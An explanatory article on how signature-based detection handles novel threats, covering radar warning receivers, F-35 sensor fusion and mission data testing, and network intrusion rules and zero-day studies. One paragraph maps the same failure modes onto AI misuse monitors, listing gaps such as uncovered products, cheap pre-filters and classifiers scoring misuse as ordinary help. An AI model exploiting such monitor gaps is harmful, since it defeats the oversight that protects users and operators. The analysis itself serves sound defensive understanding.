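# Threat libraries and novel threats: what signature-based detection does with unmatched inputs, in fighter aircraft and in AI misuse monitoring

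## What is a threat library, and what can happen to a signal that matches nothing in it?

A threat library is a stored set of descriptions of known threats. A detection system compares each new observation with these descriptions and, if one matches closely enough, identifies the observation as that threat. Military aircraft use such libraries to recognise hostile radars, and antivirus programs use them to recognise malicious files. The measurable features that identify a known threat are called its signature, so this method is called signature-based detection.

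A novel threat is one that nobody has described yet, so it has no entry in the library. An unmatched input is any signal, event or request that fits no entry closely enough for the system to identify it. Many unmatched inputs are harmless, and a novel threat may look enough like an existing entry to be misidentified as that entry. Designers choose what a system does with unmatched inputs, and their choice is sometimes disputed. For example, a common claim about the F-35 fighter is that its software hides them from the pilot. Radar warning is a good place to start because it uses few measurements and matches them with simple arithmetic.

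### How a receiver puts a name to a radar

A radar sends out short pulses of radio energy and picks up the echoes. An emitter is any device that sends out radio energy, such as a radar or a jammer. A radar warning receiver on an aircraft picks up radar pulses without sending out any of its own, and tells the crew what kind of radar is pointing at them.

*Reading — Electromagnetic Support*, a US Air Force Academy course text, describes how a receiver measures a radar signal. A single pulse gives the receiver a carrier frequency, a pulse width (how long the pulse lasts), a time of arrival and a direction. Two pulses from the same radar give the pulse repetition interval, the time from one pulse to the next, which is the most informative measurement. With many pulses, the receiver can also work out the scan rate, or how often the radar's beam sweeps back across the aircraft.

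Pulses from every radar in range arrive mixed together, as many as a million a second according to RF Cafe's *Signal Sorting Methods and Direction Finding*, which reproduces a US Navy handbook. The processor first sorts them into groups by frequency, direction and width. Within each group, it subtracts successive arrival times to get the interval between pulses before consulting the library. Direction is excellent for sorting but doesn't help identify the radar, and reflections can badly distort the apparent pulse width.

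Operators once identified radars by hand, a process that Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) call "a memory game" in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Radar signals carried clear marks of the hardware that produced them, so an operator could measure a handful of parameters and look them up in tables that intelligence analysts had built from earlier encounters. A clear match identified the radar, and operators recorded partial and missing matches for further study. Later the equipment took over the measuring, and mission data files replaced the paper tables. These files are threat libraries loaded onto the aircraft, and they also set where some of its sensors search. Modern receivers may record hundreds of parameters where the early ones recorded a few, but identification still depends on matching them to recorded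 signals. Vedula and colleagues think this approach is now reaching its limits, partly because radars whose signals are set in software can produce waveforms that no analyst has recorded.

The receiver depends on the library by design. According to USAFA, electronic intelligence collects everything it can about any possible threat and produces the library. The warning receiver only has to identify emitters already in that library, fast enough to help the crew.

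Raytheon's *Functional Requirements Specification* (1977), written for a US Navy jamming system, describes a library in which each entry lists a type of scan and the minimum and maximum frequency, pulse interval, pulse width and scan rate. Each entry also contains codes for the type of emitter and the countermeasure to use, and values for calculating how dangerous the emitter is. The software has to either settle on a single entry or conclude that the emitter matches none. If several entries match, it chooses one using a numerical weight that the programmers set beforehand.

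Threat libraries store ranges, even though exact values would separate radars much better, partly because a radar's parameters can change. Gupta, Hareesh and Mahla (2011), in *Electronic Warfare*, found that an emitter's parameters drift as it ages, and that one emitter may work at several multiples of its basic pulse rate, such as 550, 1,100 and 2,200. The measuring equipment and conditions can also affect the measurements. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, address the harder problem of telling individual radars apart. They recorded 12 transmitters on four receiver channels over three sessions, and altered the transmitters' temperature in one session, so that researchers can look for methods that still work under such changes.

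Setting the width of the range therefore means judging how much variation to allow. One of the methods Gupta and colleagues propose draws a 95 per cent interval around each known emitter's usual values and treats anything outside every interval as a new emitter. If each interval holds 95 per cent of genuine readings, and a match requires three independent measurements all to fall inside, then about 14 per cent of readings from a known radar will fail to match it (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14), so some unmatched signals will come from radars already in the library.

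### One entry and two unfamiliar radars

In an invented example, a library holds one entry, for a hostile radar that guides missiles. Two radars that are not in the library come into range. One is a new version of the hostile radar, and the other is a civil radar used to monitor ships in a harbour.

| | Frequency (GHz) | Pulse interval (microseconds) | Pulse width (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
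| Library entry: hostile radar | 9.20–9.40 | 480–520 | 0.8–1.2 |
| New version of the hostile radar | 9.35 | 540 | 0.9 |
| Civil harbour radar | 9.38 | 545 | 1.0 |

A strict rule requires all three values to lie inside the stored ranges. The new hostile radar passes on frequency and pulse width but fails on pulse interval, so it goes unmatched. The harbour radar also goes unmatched, which is a good result because the crew get no missile warning about a harmless set. Failing to match the hostile radar is a bad result, but the output does not distinguish the two cases.

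Widening the pulse interval range to 450–550 would let the new hostile radar match, and the crew would get a warning with roughly the right name. But the harbour radar would also match and trigger the same warning. Someone who knew both radars in advance could end the range at 542 and get both answers right, but a hostile radar whose pulse interval was known in advance would already be in the library. Accepting any two of the three measurements is no better, because both radars would still match, and so would anything else with a similar frequency and pulse width, whatever its pulse interval.

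Another remedy is to describe the harmless radars as well. The US Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) treats data on commercial systems and American military systems, as well as data on adversaries, as essential for identifying signals correctly. If we return to the strict rule and add an entry for the harbour radar, with a pulse interval of 530–560 and the same ranges as before for the other two measurements, the harbour radar is identified correctly. But the new hostile radar, at 540, also matches that entry, so the crew see a reassuring but wrong identification instead of an unidentified signal.

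If the library has both the harbour entry and the loosened hostile entry, each radar matches both, and the weights determine which entry is chosen. Gupta and colleagues describe a common solution, which is to give the overlapping range to the emitter with the highest priority, but they note that such priorities are subjective and hard to assign. If the hostile entry is favoured, every harbour radar triggers a warning, but if the civil entry is favoured, the new missile radar is misidentified as a harbour radar.

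Loose matching criteria contributed to an accident on 22 March 2003, when a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. Patriot was matching flight paths and other characteristics rather than radar pulses, but the logic was the same. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radars) drew on the many such missiles available worldwide and were "very broad". The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and fitted to the known threat from Iraq. The board also listed other contributory factors. The aircraft's electronic identification system had a fault that the crew did not know about, and the battery lacked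 one set of identification codes and had poor communications with its headquarters. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to trust the system.

### Five fates of a novel threat

Suppression, in the useful sense, means that a system had the input and kept it from the people who might have acted on it. Five things can happen to a novel threat, and only two of them fit that description, so a system that fails to warn about a novel threat has not necessarily suppressed it.

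**The receiver never samples it.** A receiver cannot report signals outside the bands it covers, and each tenfold increase in bandwidth reduces its sensitivity by about a factor of ten, according to USAFA. Some radars spread their energy so thinly that they stay below the receiver's detection floor even while tracking the aircraft. Heat-seeking missiles need no radio signal. Detecting these threats requires a different sensor, because the receiver has detected nothing that a change to the library or display could reveal.

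**The system filters it out as clutter.** This suppression usually has a good reason. *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the operator's manual for the US Army's CH-47 helicopter, describes an interference blanker that shuts off part of the warning system whenever certain of the helicopter's own transmitters are working, so that they do not show up as false threats. The blanker would also remove a real threat pulse that arrived in the same band at the same moment. Raytheon specified an adjustable threshold below which the equipment would encode no pulses, and a sorting unit that collected 10 to 12 pulses before opening a file on a new emitter. A radar that sent only a few pulses could remain among the unsorted ones, which the main processor received only on request. When crowded airwaves force the CH-47's receiver into a less sensitive mode, a flashing symbol and a voice message alert the crew, who then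 know that they may be missing something but not what it is.

**The system mistakes it for a known type.** This can happen by accident, as in the harbour example, but some systems do it by design. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that tries a library for the local area, then a general library, and finally a file that gives only the emitter's suspected function. That last file always returns an answer, so no input remains unidentified. A guess about function may well help a crew more than no answer, but the output no longer shows which signals were unfamiliar. The crew still see the signal, but under the wrong name, so this is misidentification rather than suppression.

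**Some systems keep an unmatched signal and label it unknown.** The CH-47 display shows a "U" for a threat it has detected but cannot identify as a specific type, and Raytheon's 1977 design also had a symbol for unknown emitters. A system that relies on signature matching can therefore still show the crew signals it cannot match. An unknown symbol can also help update the library. Under the Department of the Air Force's procedures, a problem that aircrew report after a mission, including one caused by a new threat, can lead to a library change.

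**The system records the signal but does not show it.** The CH-47 display shows only the seven highest-priority threats, so an unknown signal appears only if it ranks high enough against identified ones. Raytheon's design calculated an emitter's priority from values in its library entry. An unmatched emitter has no entry, so its rank would depend on whatever default the programmers chose. The operator could also choose to see only certain types of emitter, which would presumably hide one of unknown type. A hidden signal is suppressed for the crew, but if the record survives, an analyst can study it after landing and write a new entry, though even an urgent update can take weeks or months. According to RF Cafe, however, few radar warning receivers save their data for later use, and without saved data a signal left off the screen cannot be studied later.

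### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A missed detection is a harmful input that raises no alert, and a false alarm is an alert raised by a harmless one. In the example above, the strict rule risked a missed detection and the loose rule caused a false alarm. An unknown symbol can lead to either error, depending on how the crew respond to it. If they treat every "U" as a warning, a new missile radar marked "U" is a success and a harbour radar marked "U" is a false alarm. If they have learned to ignore the symbol, the missile radar is in practice a missed detection.

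The share of a loose rule's alarms that are false depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are harmful. The University of Texas' *Intrusion Detection* lecture gives an example from network security. Suppose that 1 per cent of connections are attacks, and that a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of attacks and 90 per cent of harmless connections. Out of 10,000 connections, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless connections, so about 92 per cent of its alarms are false.

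False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rarer. Axelsson (1999) argued that, on reasonable assumptions about how rare intrusions are, the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than anything else and would have to fall to around 1 in 100,000. That figure is for computer networks and would not apply to a cockpit, but the base rate matters there too. For example, a rule that mistakes harbour radars for missile radars is a nuisance on a coast with one harbour, but it becomes useless when there are fifty harbours.

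The same questions apply to misuse monitors, which check requests to an AI model, the model's answers or a user's activity for harmful use, such as help with breaking into a computer network. A monitor may rely on a classifier, a trained model that assigns an input to a category or gives it a score, instead of the stored ranges a warning receiver uses. A new kind of misuse can still have any of the five outcomes. The monitor may not cover the product or the part of the conversation where the misuse takes place. A first check that uses little compute may discard the request before a more careful check runs. The classifier may score the request as ordinary programming help, or the system may mark it as unfamiliar and pass it to a person. The system may also record it in a log that nobody reads.

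## Does a fifth-generation fighter hide what it cannot identify?

Fifth-generation fighters, such as the American F-22 and F-35, are stealthy combat aircraft whose software combines reports from several sensors into a single picture for the pilot, a process called sensor fusion. For each object, the software keeps a track, a running record of the object's estimated position, movement and identity.

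Published accounts of the F-35 support the claim that a gap in the mission data file can leave a threat unnamed, and may also stop the aircraft from collecting the threat's signal at all. They do not support the stronger claim that fusion leaves an object off the display if it matches nothing in the file. Leaving it off would be suppression in the sense used above, because the aircraft would have detected a threat without showing it to the pilot.

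### How the F-35 builds a track

*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) describes the process step by step. All four authors were engineers at Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35. The paper explains the design but does not measure how well it identifies threats.

The aircraft carries a radar, an electronic warfare system that picks up signals from other radars, six infrared cameras that cover every direction, a separate infrared targeting system, and a communications suite that also helps to identify other aircraft. Friendly aircraft send their own data over radio links. Each report from these sources goes to one of two software models, one for objects in the air and one for objects on the surface, or to both if the object could be either.

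The model begins with data association, which means working out whether a report updates an existing track or might come from a new object. Suppose the software already has a track for an aircraft due north. A new infrared report from almost the same direction probably belongs to that aircraft, but a report from the east, where there is no track, could start a new one.

The software then estimates the object's movement and identity separately. The movement estimate gives a position and velocity, with an estimate of their accuracy. The identity estimate gives the object's affiliation (friendly or hostile, for example), class and exact type, with a level of confidence. The pilot can also program a rule for how much the sensors must establish, and how confidently, before the system declares what the object is for the purposes of the rules of engagement.

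About once a second, the software ranks the tracks and checks whether each one is accurate and complete enough. If a track lacks a range or type, the software sends a request to a scheduler, which picks a sensor and mode that could supply the missing information. The scheduler has to balance these requests against the general search for new objects. Meanwhile, the results of fusion go to the cockpit display, the weapons and the system that controls countermeasures.

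### What a missing match changes

None of these steps requires a library match to create a track. Lemons and colleagues describe data association as comparing a report with existing tracks, and the software can estimate where something is without knowing what it is. A poor identity estimate leads to more sensing, so the sensors should, if anything, collect more data on an unidentified object.

Suppose the new hostile radar from the earlier example is mounted on a lorry. Its pulse interval of 540 microseconds is outside the stored range, so the electronic warfare system cannot identify it. The system can still measure the signal's direction, and if it passes that on, fusion can open a surface track with a direction but no type. The scheduler could then point the aircraft's radar or targeting camera that way. If a second F-35 has picked up the same signal from another position, the two directions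 cross at the lorry, which could give the pilot an accurate location for the unidentified radar.

F-35s do not need to identify a signal before sharing information about it, either. According to Lemons and colleagues, the F-35's own datalink carries raw information about radio signals as well as finished tracks. Aviation Today (2018) reports that each F-35 sends the others only its own sensor measurements, so that they can draw their own conclusions without reusing second-hand ones.

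Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for fusion and one of Lemons's co-authors, gave Aviation Today the example of an F-35 with 35 aircraft nearby. The infrared sensors pick up all 35, but give only a direction for each and cannot tell friend from foe. The electronic warfare system picks up 22 and the radar covers six. The electronic warfare system therefore has no signal from the other 13 to compare with a library. The radar covers at most six of those 13, so the F-35's own sensors detect at least seven aircraft only by their heat. Yet the display shows all 35, with their locations and which are hostile, and the software gives a percentage for its confidence in each judgement.

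Frey's example is good evidence that an object can appear on the display without a matching radio signal. It is weaker evidence about objects that remain unidentified, because the system in the example eventually sorts friend from foe with help from allied data. It is also a teaching example from the manufacturer, and no test results support its numbers.

Colonel Carl Schaefer, the Air Force's top official for integrating the F-35, described a similar order of events in Fox News' *Air Force develops threat data base for F-35*. He said the aircraft first combines the input from its sensors and then compares the result with the mission data. The match "can tell you what the threat is", he said. On this account, the library names something the aircraft has already detected.

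Schaefer's account simplifies an important point, though, because some matching happens before fusion begins. Lemons and colleagues explain that the electronic warfare system uses the mission data file to identify emitters and sends emitter tracks to fusion. If the electronic warfare system discarded signals it could not match, fusion would never receive them, and a threat that only this system could detect would never get a track. Lemons and colleagues do not explain what the system does with such signals, so the strong claim is easier to defend at this stage than at fusion.

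A missing match causes other problems, even if the pilot can see the object. The F-35's countermeasures can use self-protection plans written for specific threats, but the system can have no such plan for a threat it has not identified. The object may also fail to meet the pilot's rule for declaring it hostile. A pilot could have an accurate position for a new missile radar but no tailored defence against it and no grounds to attack it.

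### What the designers were trying to remove

Fusion does remove some things from the display. Lemons and colleagues describe this as one of their biggest design problems, because the F-35's sensors and datalinks produce so many reports. They had to make sure that the displayed tracks "were real and not duplicated", and the last few software versions of the main development phase concentrated on clutter.

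If two aircraft measure the position of the same radar and their answers differ by a few kilometres, software that fails to connect the reports will show a duplicate radar. False tracks come from noise or reflections, where there is no object. Neither problem depends on whether a real object matches the library.

Skaff (2013), the principal engineer for the F-35's pilot interface, explains why designers cared so much about this. As a new F-16 pilot, he flew in an exercise against fighters that had just received a datalink. The datalink put every track, friendly or hostile, on top of their radar display, and their pilots stared at the display and lost sight of the fight outside. Skaff's side joked afterwards that "they died with more SA than anyone" (SA is situational awareness). Earlier fighters had left pilots or weapons officers to combine separate displays in their heads. Later ones put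 everything on one display but showed several symbols for the same object. Skaff presents fusion as the remedy for both problems.

Efforts to reduce clutter could still hide a novel threat by accident. If the software accepts a track as real only after several detections, or only when two sensors agree, it may reject a radar that transmits once and briefly. It might also reject a known radar that did the same, but the mission data file could help the receiver look for that radar again. The software could also attach a new radar's signals to the track of a known vehicle parked beside it, in which case the pilot would see one symbol with a familiar name. The design makes these errors possible, but no published test of the F-35 shows how often they occur.

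### The mission data file also decides where to listen

Lemons and colleagues explain that a mission data file gives the electronic warfare system descriptions of "emitters of interest", both for identification and for its scan schedule. The scan schedule sets which frequencies the receivers listen to, when and for how long. A receiver cannot monitor every frequency fully all the time, so the schedule concentrates on those where signals are expected.

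The effect can be large. Suppose a radar's beam sweeps across the aircraft every five seconds and lands on it for 50 milliseconds each time. The receiver listens to the radar's frequency for 20 milliseconds at a time. If the timing is random, the chance that a sweep overlaps with a listening period is the sum of the two durations, 70 milliseconds, divided by the time between listening periods.

| How often the receiver listens | Chance of catching one sweep | Chance of catching at least one sweep in a minute |
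|---|---|---|
| Every 0.1 seconds | 70% | More than 99.9% |
| Every 10 seconds | 0.7% | About 8% |

These numbers are invented, and they treat sweeps as independent. But they show how a library could affect detection as well as identification. If analysts had written an entry for the radar, the receiver might check its frequency every tenth of a second and catch it almost at once. Without an entry, the receiver might check only every ten seconds, and would need about eight minutes for an even chance of catching a single sweep.

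How much this matters depends on how the new threat differs from the old ones. The new hostile radar in the earlier example transmits at 9.35 gigahertz, within the frequency range of the library entry it fails to match. The receiver would already be listening there for the older version, so it would probably collect the new signal but fail to identify it. The receiver is more likely to miss a radar that transmits at frequencies where the library has no entries. If that happens, the aircraft has not hidden the signal from the pilot, because it never collected it.

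The aircraft's hardware also limits what it can detect, whatever the file contains. Lemons and colleagues describe antennas for the electronic warfare system that cover portions of two frequency bands, and the design leaves room to add radar warning in a third. The aircraft can also find threats in other ways. If a hostile fighter's radar signal is not collected, the fighter still gives off heat, and the F-35's radar may detect the fighter itself. A radar on the ground among buildings and other vehicles is harder to pick out in either way.

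The F-35's scan schedules are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much listening time it gives to frequencies with no known threats. Reserving some time for those frequencies would reduce the problem but not remove it, and would leave less time for known threats.

### What the Pentagon's testers found

*F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, part of the fiscal year 2017 annual report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), explains that mission data control how the sensors search, so that the aircraft can identify and correlate what they detect, including friendly as well as hostile radars. The US Reprogramming Laboratory in Florida packages the data files into mission data loads, one for each region where the aircraft might fight and another for testing and training.

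DOT&E's main complaint was that the laboratory could not test these loads properly. Engineers check a load by feeding simulated radar signals into the F-35's electronic warfare system and radar. To imitate a modern air defence network, they need many signals at once, from missile batteries, aircraft and supporting radars. A 2014 study for the F-35 programme office concluded that each of the laboratory's two test lines needed between 16 and 20 upgraded signal channels. In its 2014 and 2015 budgets, the Pentagon had set aside $45 million for improvements, but the programme office failed to start the contracts.

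By 2019 each line had eight high-fidelity channels, up from three. In its fiscal year 2020 report, DOT&E called this a substantial improvement but still far short of what the study had recommended. Some of the equipment also could not reproduce open-air conditions when passing simulated signals to the sensors. Flight tests might have exposed errors the laboratory missed, but the programme office had cut funding for flight tests of new loads.

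Aircraft went into service despite these gaps. According to the 2017 report, Lockheed Martin was delivering F-35s with an early mission data load that was only partially tested and not verified, so the risk of using them in combat was undetermined. DOT&E also expected that the first finished loads would not be fully tested against all the threats in the coming operational trials, "let alone in actual combat".

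Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the F-35 programme, was more reassuring. He told reporters that the regions where American forces were operating had "adequate Mission Data Files", according to Osborn, in *"Mission data files" are extensive on-board data systems*. Both judgements can be right, because Winter was talking about current operations, while DOT&E was asking whether the laboratory could prepare the aircraft for a war against an opponent with the most modern air defences.

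DOT&E's findings bear only indirectly on the claim about hidden threats, because none of them describes an F-35 that detected an unmatched emitter and left it off the display. They show that the Pentagon had not thoroughly checked whether the library would identify the radars it was supposed to contain, so some known threats might go unmatched or get the wrong name. A 2016 exercise that tested the laboratory's response to an urgent new threat also showed that staff had no quick way to detect ambiguities in the data. Overlapping entries, like those for the harbour radar and the missile radar in the earlier example, would be one source of ambiguity.

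Later evidence is thin. DOT&E finished its main operational assessment of the F-35 in February 2024, but the public has seen only a heavily redacted version, which the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained through a freedom of information request. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* notes that the overall conclusions are redacted. In the annex on newer software, DOT&E (2024) describes which missions the test teams flew, but most of the findings on combat effectiveness are redacted. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from the report for fiscal year 2025, has no section on mission data. It states that the office could not assess the effectiveness of the newest software for most of the fleet because the software had not been tested enough.

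### What the pilot sees

According to Skaff, the most useful public source on the F-35's symbols, the main tactical display shows enemies as red diamonds, friends as green circles and suspects as yellow squares. The shapes differ so that pilots do not have to rely on colour alone, and every country that flies the aircraft uses the same symbols.

An unmatched emitter might well appear as a yellow square, but Skaff does not say so. "Suspect" could mean an object the system classifies as probably hostile, or it could cover anything the system has not identified. A signal with a known direction but no known distance might need a different symbol, or might not appear until another sensor had located it. Skaff wrote in 2013, about five years before the main development phase ended, and later software may have changed the rules.

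Other public statements leave the same gap. A senior Air Force official told Warrior Maven, a defence news site, that without a library entry the aircraft "will not know exactly what the threat will be". The official was talking about identification, so the remark does not establish that the aircraft ignores such threats. In an editor's note to Skaff's article, a pilot who had flown both the F-22 and the F-35 is quoted calling the designer of the F-35's cockpit a genius, but the quotation does not mention unknown emitters. TWZ's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* reports that in Project Overwatch, a recent flight test of AI identification on the F-35, the pilot saw information from both the existing system and the new one, but that does not reveal what the existing system shows when it finds no match.

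The rules that determine which tracks the F-35 and F-22 display are not public, so the strong claim, that these fighters hide whatever they cannot identify, is unproven. The design that Lemons and colleagues describe is evidence against it, because a system that spends sensor time trying to identify an object is presumably not ignoring it. But they do not say that every track reaches the pilot, and a filter between the track file and the display could still remove some unidentified objects.

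The equivalent rules for the CH-47 helicopter's older and simpler warning receiver are public. *TM 1-1520-240-10* specifies the "U" for unidentified threats and the limit of seven symbols. It also specifies that new threats appear in bold, and that a threat whose signal disappears stays on the display as a dotted outline for ten seconds. Voice messages also announce threats, so the crew do not have to watch the display. The manual's other threat symbols are stand-ins because the real ones are classified, but the "U" is genuine. The seven symbols go to the most lethal threats, and lethality is hard to judge for a radar of unknown type, so even this receiver, which has no sensor fusion, can leave a novel threat off the display.

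The F-35 also ranks its tracks, but apparently not by identity alone. According to Aviation Today, the system automatically gives a nearby target high priority and concentrates its sensors on identifying it. That should help with an unidentified aircraft at close range, but less with a new missile system that can hit the F-35 from far away, because the system may give a distant target less prominence until it has identified the danger.

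## How often does signature-based detection catch a new cyberattack?

The F-35's threat library is secret, but many of the libraries that protect computer networks are public, so researchers can launch attacks on a test network and count how many raise an alert. Holm (2014) did this in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, using an old rule set for Snort, a widely used detection system. Snort detected about 54 per cent of the attacks that were public before the rule set came out, and about 17 per cent of those that became public afterwards.

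A library can therefore catch some threats that its writers had never seen, though in this test it missed most of them. The 17 per cent figure depends on which attacks count as new and which alerts count as catches. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure related things, such as how well a rule based on one sample detects later versions of the same attack.

### What a rule contains

A network intrusion detection system compares traffic between computers with a threat library made up of rules. Snort and Suricata are two such systems, and they use almost the same rule language. A typical rule specifies a piece of text or data and where in the traffic to look for it.

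*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) gives a simple example of a rule that detects a legitimate program, OpenVAS, a free tool that security staff use to check their own networks for weaknesses. Like most programs that request web pages, OpenVAS sends its name with the request. The rule makes Suricata raise an alert if a web request from outside the network to a computer inside it has "OpenVAS" in the program-name field.

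A request from an ordinary browser meets the first two conditions but fails the third, so it raises no alert. A criminal who ran the same scanner under a different name would also go unnoticed, while a tester hired by the organisation would set off a false alarm. These are the same two errors as in the radar example, although this rule matches text instead of a range of numbers. Teuwen and Zambon add that an analyst cannot learn from the alert which weakness the scanner was looking for or whether it found one.

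If traffic triggers no rule, the system raises no alert and the traffic continues. There is no equivalent of the "U" on the CH-47 helicopter's display, because the rules describe suspicious activity and most harmless traffic matches none of them. The commercial security centre that Teuwen and Zambon studied monitors between one and ten million connections a day, so a "U" for every unmatched connection would be useless.

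Some organisations keep a record of unmatched traffic. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, describes a common arrangement in which Snort or Suricata matches traffic against signatures while another program, Zeek, logs network activity more generally. An analyst who learns of a new attack can then search the logs for earlier signs of it.

### Why an old rule can catch a new attack

Attackers reuse parts of earlier attacks, and a rule that describes a reused part will also match the new attack. Holm found that some of the attacks on new flaws that Snort detected contained long runs of an instruction that does nothing, which rule writers already associated with attacks as a kind of padding.

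Other attacks in Holm's test went after familiar targets, either by requesting files or commands that the rules already treated as sensitive or by interfering with a log-in mechanism. In the mailing-list post *Re: Zero day attack protection*, Esler (2013) explained that the team that maintains Snort's official rules "quite often" came across a new vulnerability that an existing rule already covered. The team called this "prior coverage" and simply added a reference to the old rule.

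A signature can also detect a new attack that behaves like an old one. Zeus was a family of malicious software whose infected computers searched for their controller by looking up long lists of machine-generated web addresses, many of which did not exist. One Suricata rule, last updated in 2014, looks for repeated failed lookups of addresses with that general form. Teuwen and Zambon found that the rule had helped to detect a non-Zeus infection at the security centre in the 2020s, because the infection searched for its controller in a similar way. Although the rule is general, it had caused hardly any unnecessary work.

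How general a rule is depends partly on which feature it looks for. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) compares two rules for detecting a web page that accidentally reveals a server's settings. One looks for the page's usual name in the request, and the other looks for the page's title in the server's response. The request rule misses the page if the page has another name, and raises an alert even if the server refuses the request. It scored 0.56 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. The response rule scored 1, because it describes the leak itself rather than one particular way of causing it.

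Even more general checks provide some protection against new attacks. Roesch (2004), in *Re: Definition of Zero Day Protection*, scorned companies that advertised protection against unknown attacks. Roesch, who created Snort, thought they were mainly selling two checks, one for traffic that breaks the rules of a communication protocol and one for unusually high rates of activity. Neither requires knowledge of a particular attack, but an attack that follows the protocol and proceeds slowly would pass both.

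### What Holm's 17 per cent means

Holm tested the frequent claim that signature-based systems cannot detect zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before anyone has publicly disclosed it. Genuine zero-day attacks are hard to collect for an experiment because few people know about them, so Holm used an old rule set. Of the 356 severe attacks in the test, 173 were already public when the rule set came out. The other 183 were not yet public, so they could stand in for zero-days.

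Snort raised an alert for about 31 of the 183 newer attacks, a detection rate of 17 per cent. Holm then looked at how Snort had detected them, how often the same rules would produce false alarms, and how easily an attacker could evade those rules. After allowing for these problems, Holm gave a conservative estimate of 8.2 per cent, or about 15 attacks. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone relying on alerts, because analysts may already have switched off or learned to ignore a rule that goes off constantly.

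Snort missed nearly half of the attacks that its rule writers could have known about, so publicity alone did not ensure detection. The 54 per cent does not measure how well rules detect the attacks they describe, because rule writers do not cover every public attack.

The test covered one system with one rule set and is now more than a decade old. Holm sent some of the attacks over encrypted connections, which Snort could not read, and this may have lowered both rates. However, the detection rate for the most carefully hidden attacks may be lower than Holm's. All the attacks in the test eventually became public, and an attacker who has kept a method secret for years may have taken more care to avoid familiar components.

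### How rules perform now

Teuwen and colleagues gave 60 people, mostly master's students in cybersecurity, recordings of malicious and harmless traffic and asked them to write Suricata rules. Participants could check their rules against an early example of each attack. The researchers then tested the rules on recordings the participants had not seen, which included newer and more complicated versions of the attacks.

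| Exercise | Malicious recordings detected by participants' rules, on average | Detected by existing public rules |
|---|---|---|
| Web page that reveals server settings | 51% | Not reported |
| Malicious download after a spam email | 37% | 25% |
| Remote control of an infected computer | 52% | 67% |

These averages include the examples that participants could see, so detection of the unseen versions alone was presumably worse. Three experts from a working security centre did only slightly better than the other participants, detecting 65 per cent across all the exercises against 59 per cent, and both figures include an easy warm-up. Many participants stopped once their rule passed the visible tests. Those who carried on had no more samples and had to guess how the attack might vary, and most did not consistently improve their rule.

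The exercise was easier than Holm's test in one respect, because each hidden recording was a variation on an attack that the rule's author had just studied. A rule would probably do worse against an unrelated attack.

Evidence from real networks shows which rules are useful, but not how many attacks get past them. Teuwen and Zambon examined 390 days of data from two organisations protected by the same security centre, which used about 290,000 rules. The data included about 30 million alerts and 42 confirmed incidents. Rules no more than a week old helped detect seven incidents, four of which would have gone undetected without them. But ten incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, including one rule left unchanged for over nine.

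These figures cannot give a detection rate. The centre believed it had missed nothing because its customers had reported no other incidents, but customers cannot report intrusions they have not noticed. Rules that look for particular web addresses contributed to 32 of the 42 detections, partly because the larger organisation mainly monitored the servers that look up addresses. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) points out that such rules lose coverage when attackers move to new addresses, which helps to explain why the newest rules mattered so much.

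Libraries do not keep all their old rules active, so they can also miss old attacks. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a test in which Suricata, with 50,010 rules from May 2026, raised no alerts on a recording of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) from 2011. The botnet was novel to the library, though the test could not establish whether rule writers had retired their rules for it or never written any.

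Maintenance can also make the remaining rules narrower. When a rule causes false alarms, its maintainers may add an exception for the harmless activity responsible. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate and persist, so a library can grow while its individual rules cover less. Old rules would then gradually lose the generality that lets them catch new attacks. The effect may be smaller for network rules, since Teuwen and Zambon found that most revisions changed only descriptive information, not the matching conditions.

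### How long new attacks go unnoticed

A missed attack does more damage the longer it continues. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) describes a way to find out when zero-day attacks began. The antivirus company Symantec, where Bilge and Dumitras worked, kept a log of program files downloaded by 11 million customers' computers, including files that nobody had considered suspicious at the time. Once Symantec had signatures for an attack, they could identify the malicious files and search the log for the earliest download. If that download came before the vulnerability was publicly disclosed, the attack was a zero-day attack.

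They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months. The paper gives an average of 312 days, although the dates it lists for the 18 vulnerabilities average about 360. Fifteen of the vulnerabilities each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000 as other criminals started to use the same flaws.

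The durations are best treated as minimums. The log began in February 2008, so an attack may have started earlier without being recorded. The method also missed 24 zero-day vulnerabilities that Symantec's analysts had reported, many of them because the malicious file changed from one copy to the next. It could find only attacks that someone eventually discovered.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) collected public records on 3,758 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. In 69 cases, the evidence of exploitation came before disclosure, by a median of 4.3 days. Most of these studies' dates are not comparable, because Bilge and Dumitras dated the first known use of an attack, while most dates in the newer study record when a catalogue listed the vulnerability as exploited, which happens only after an attack has started and somebody has noticed it. The drop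 from eight months to four days is therefore not evidence that defenders have become faster at noticing attacks.

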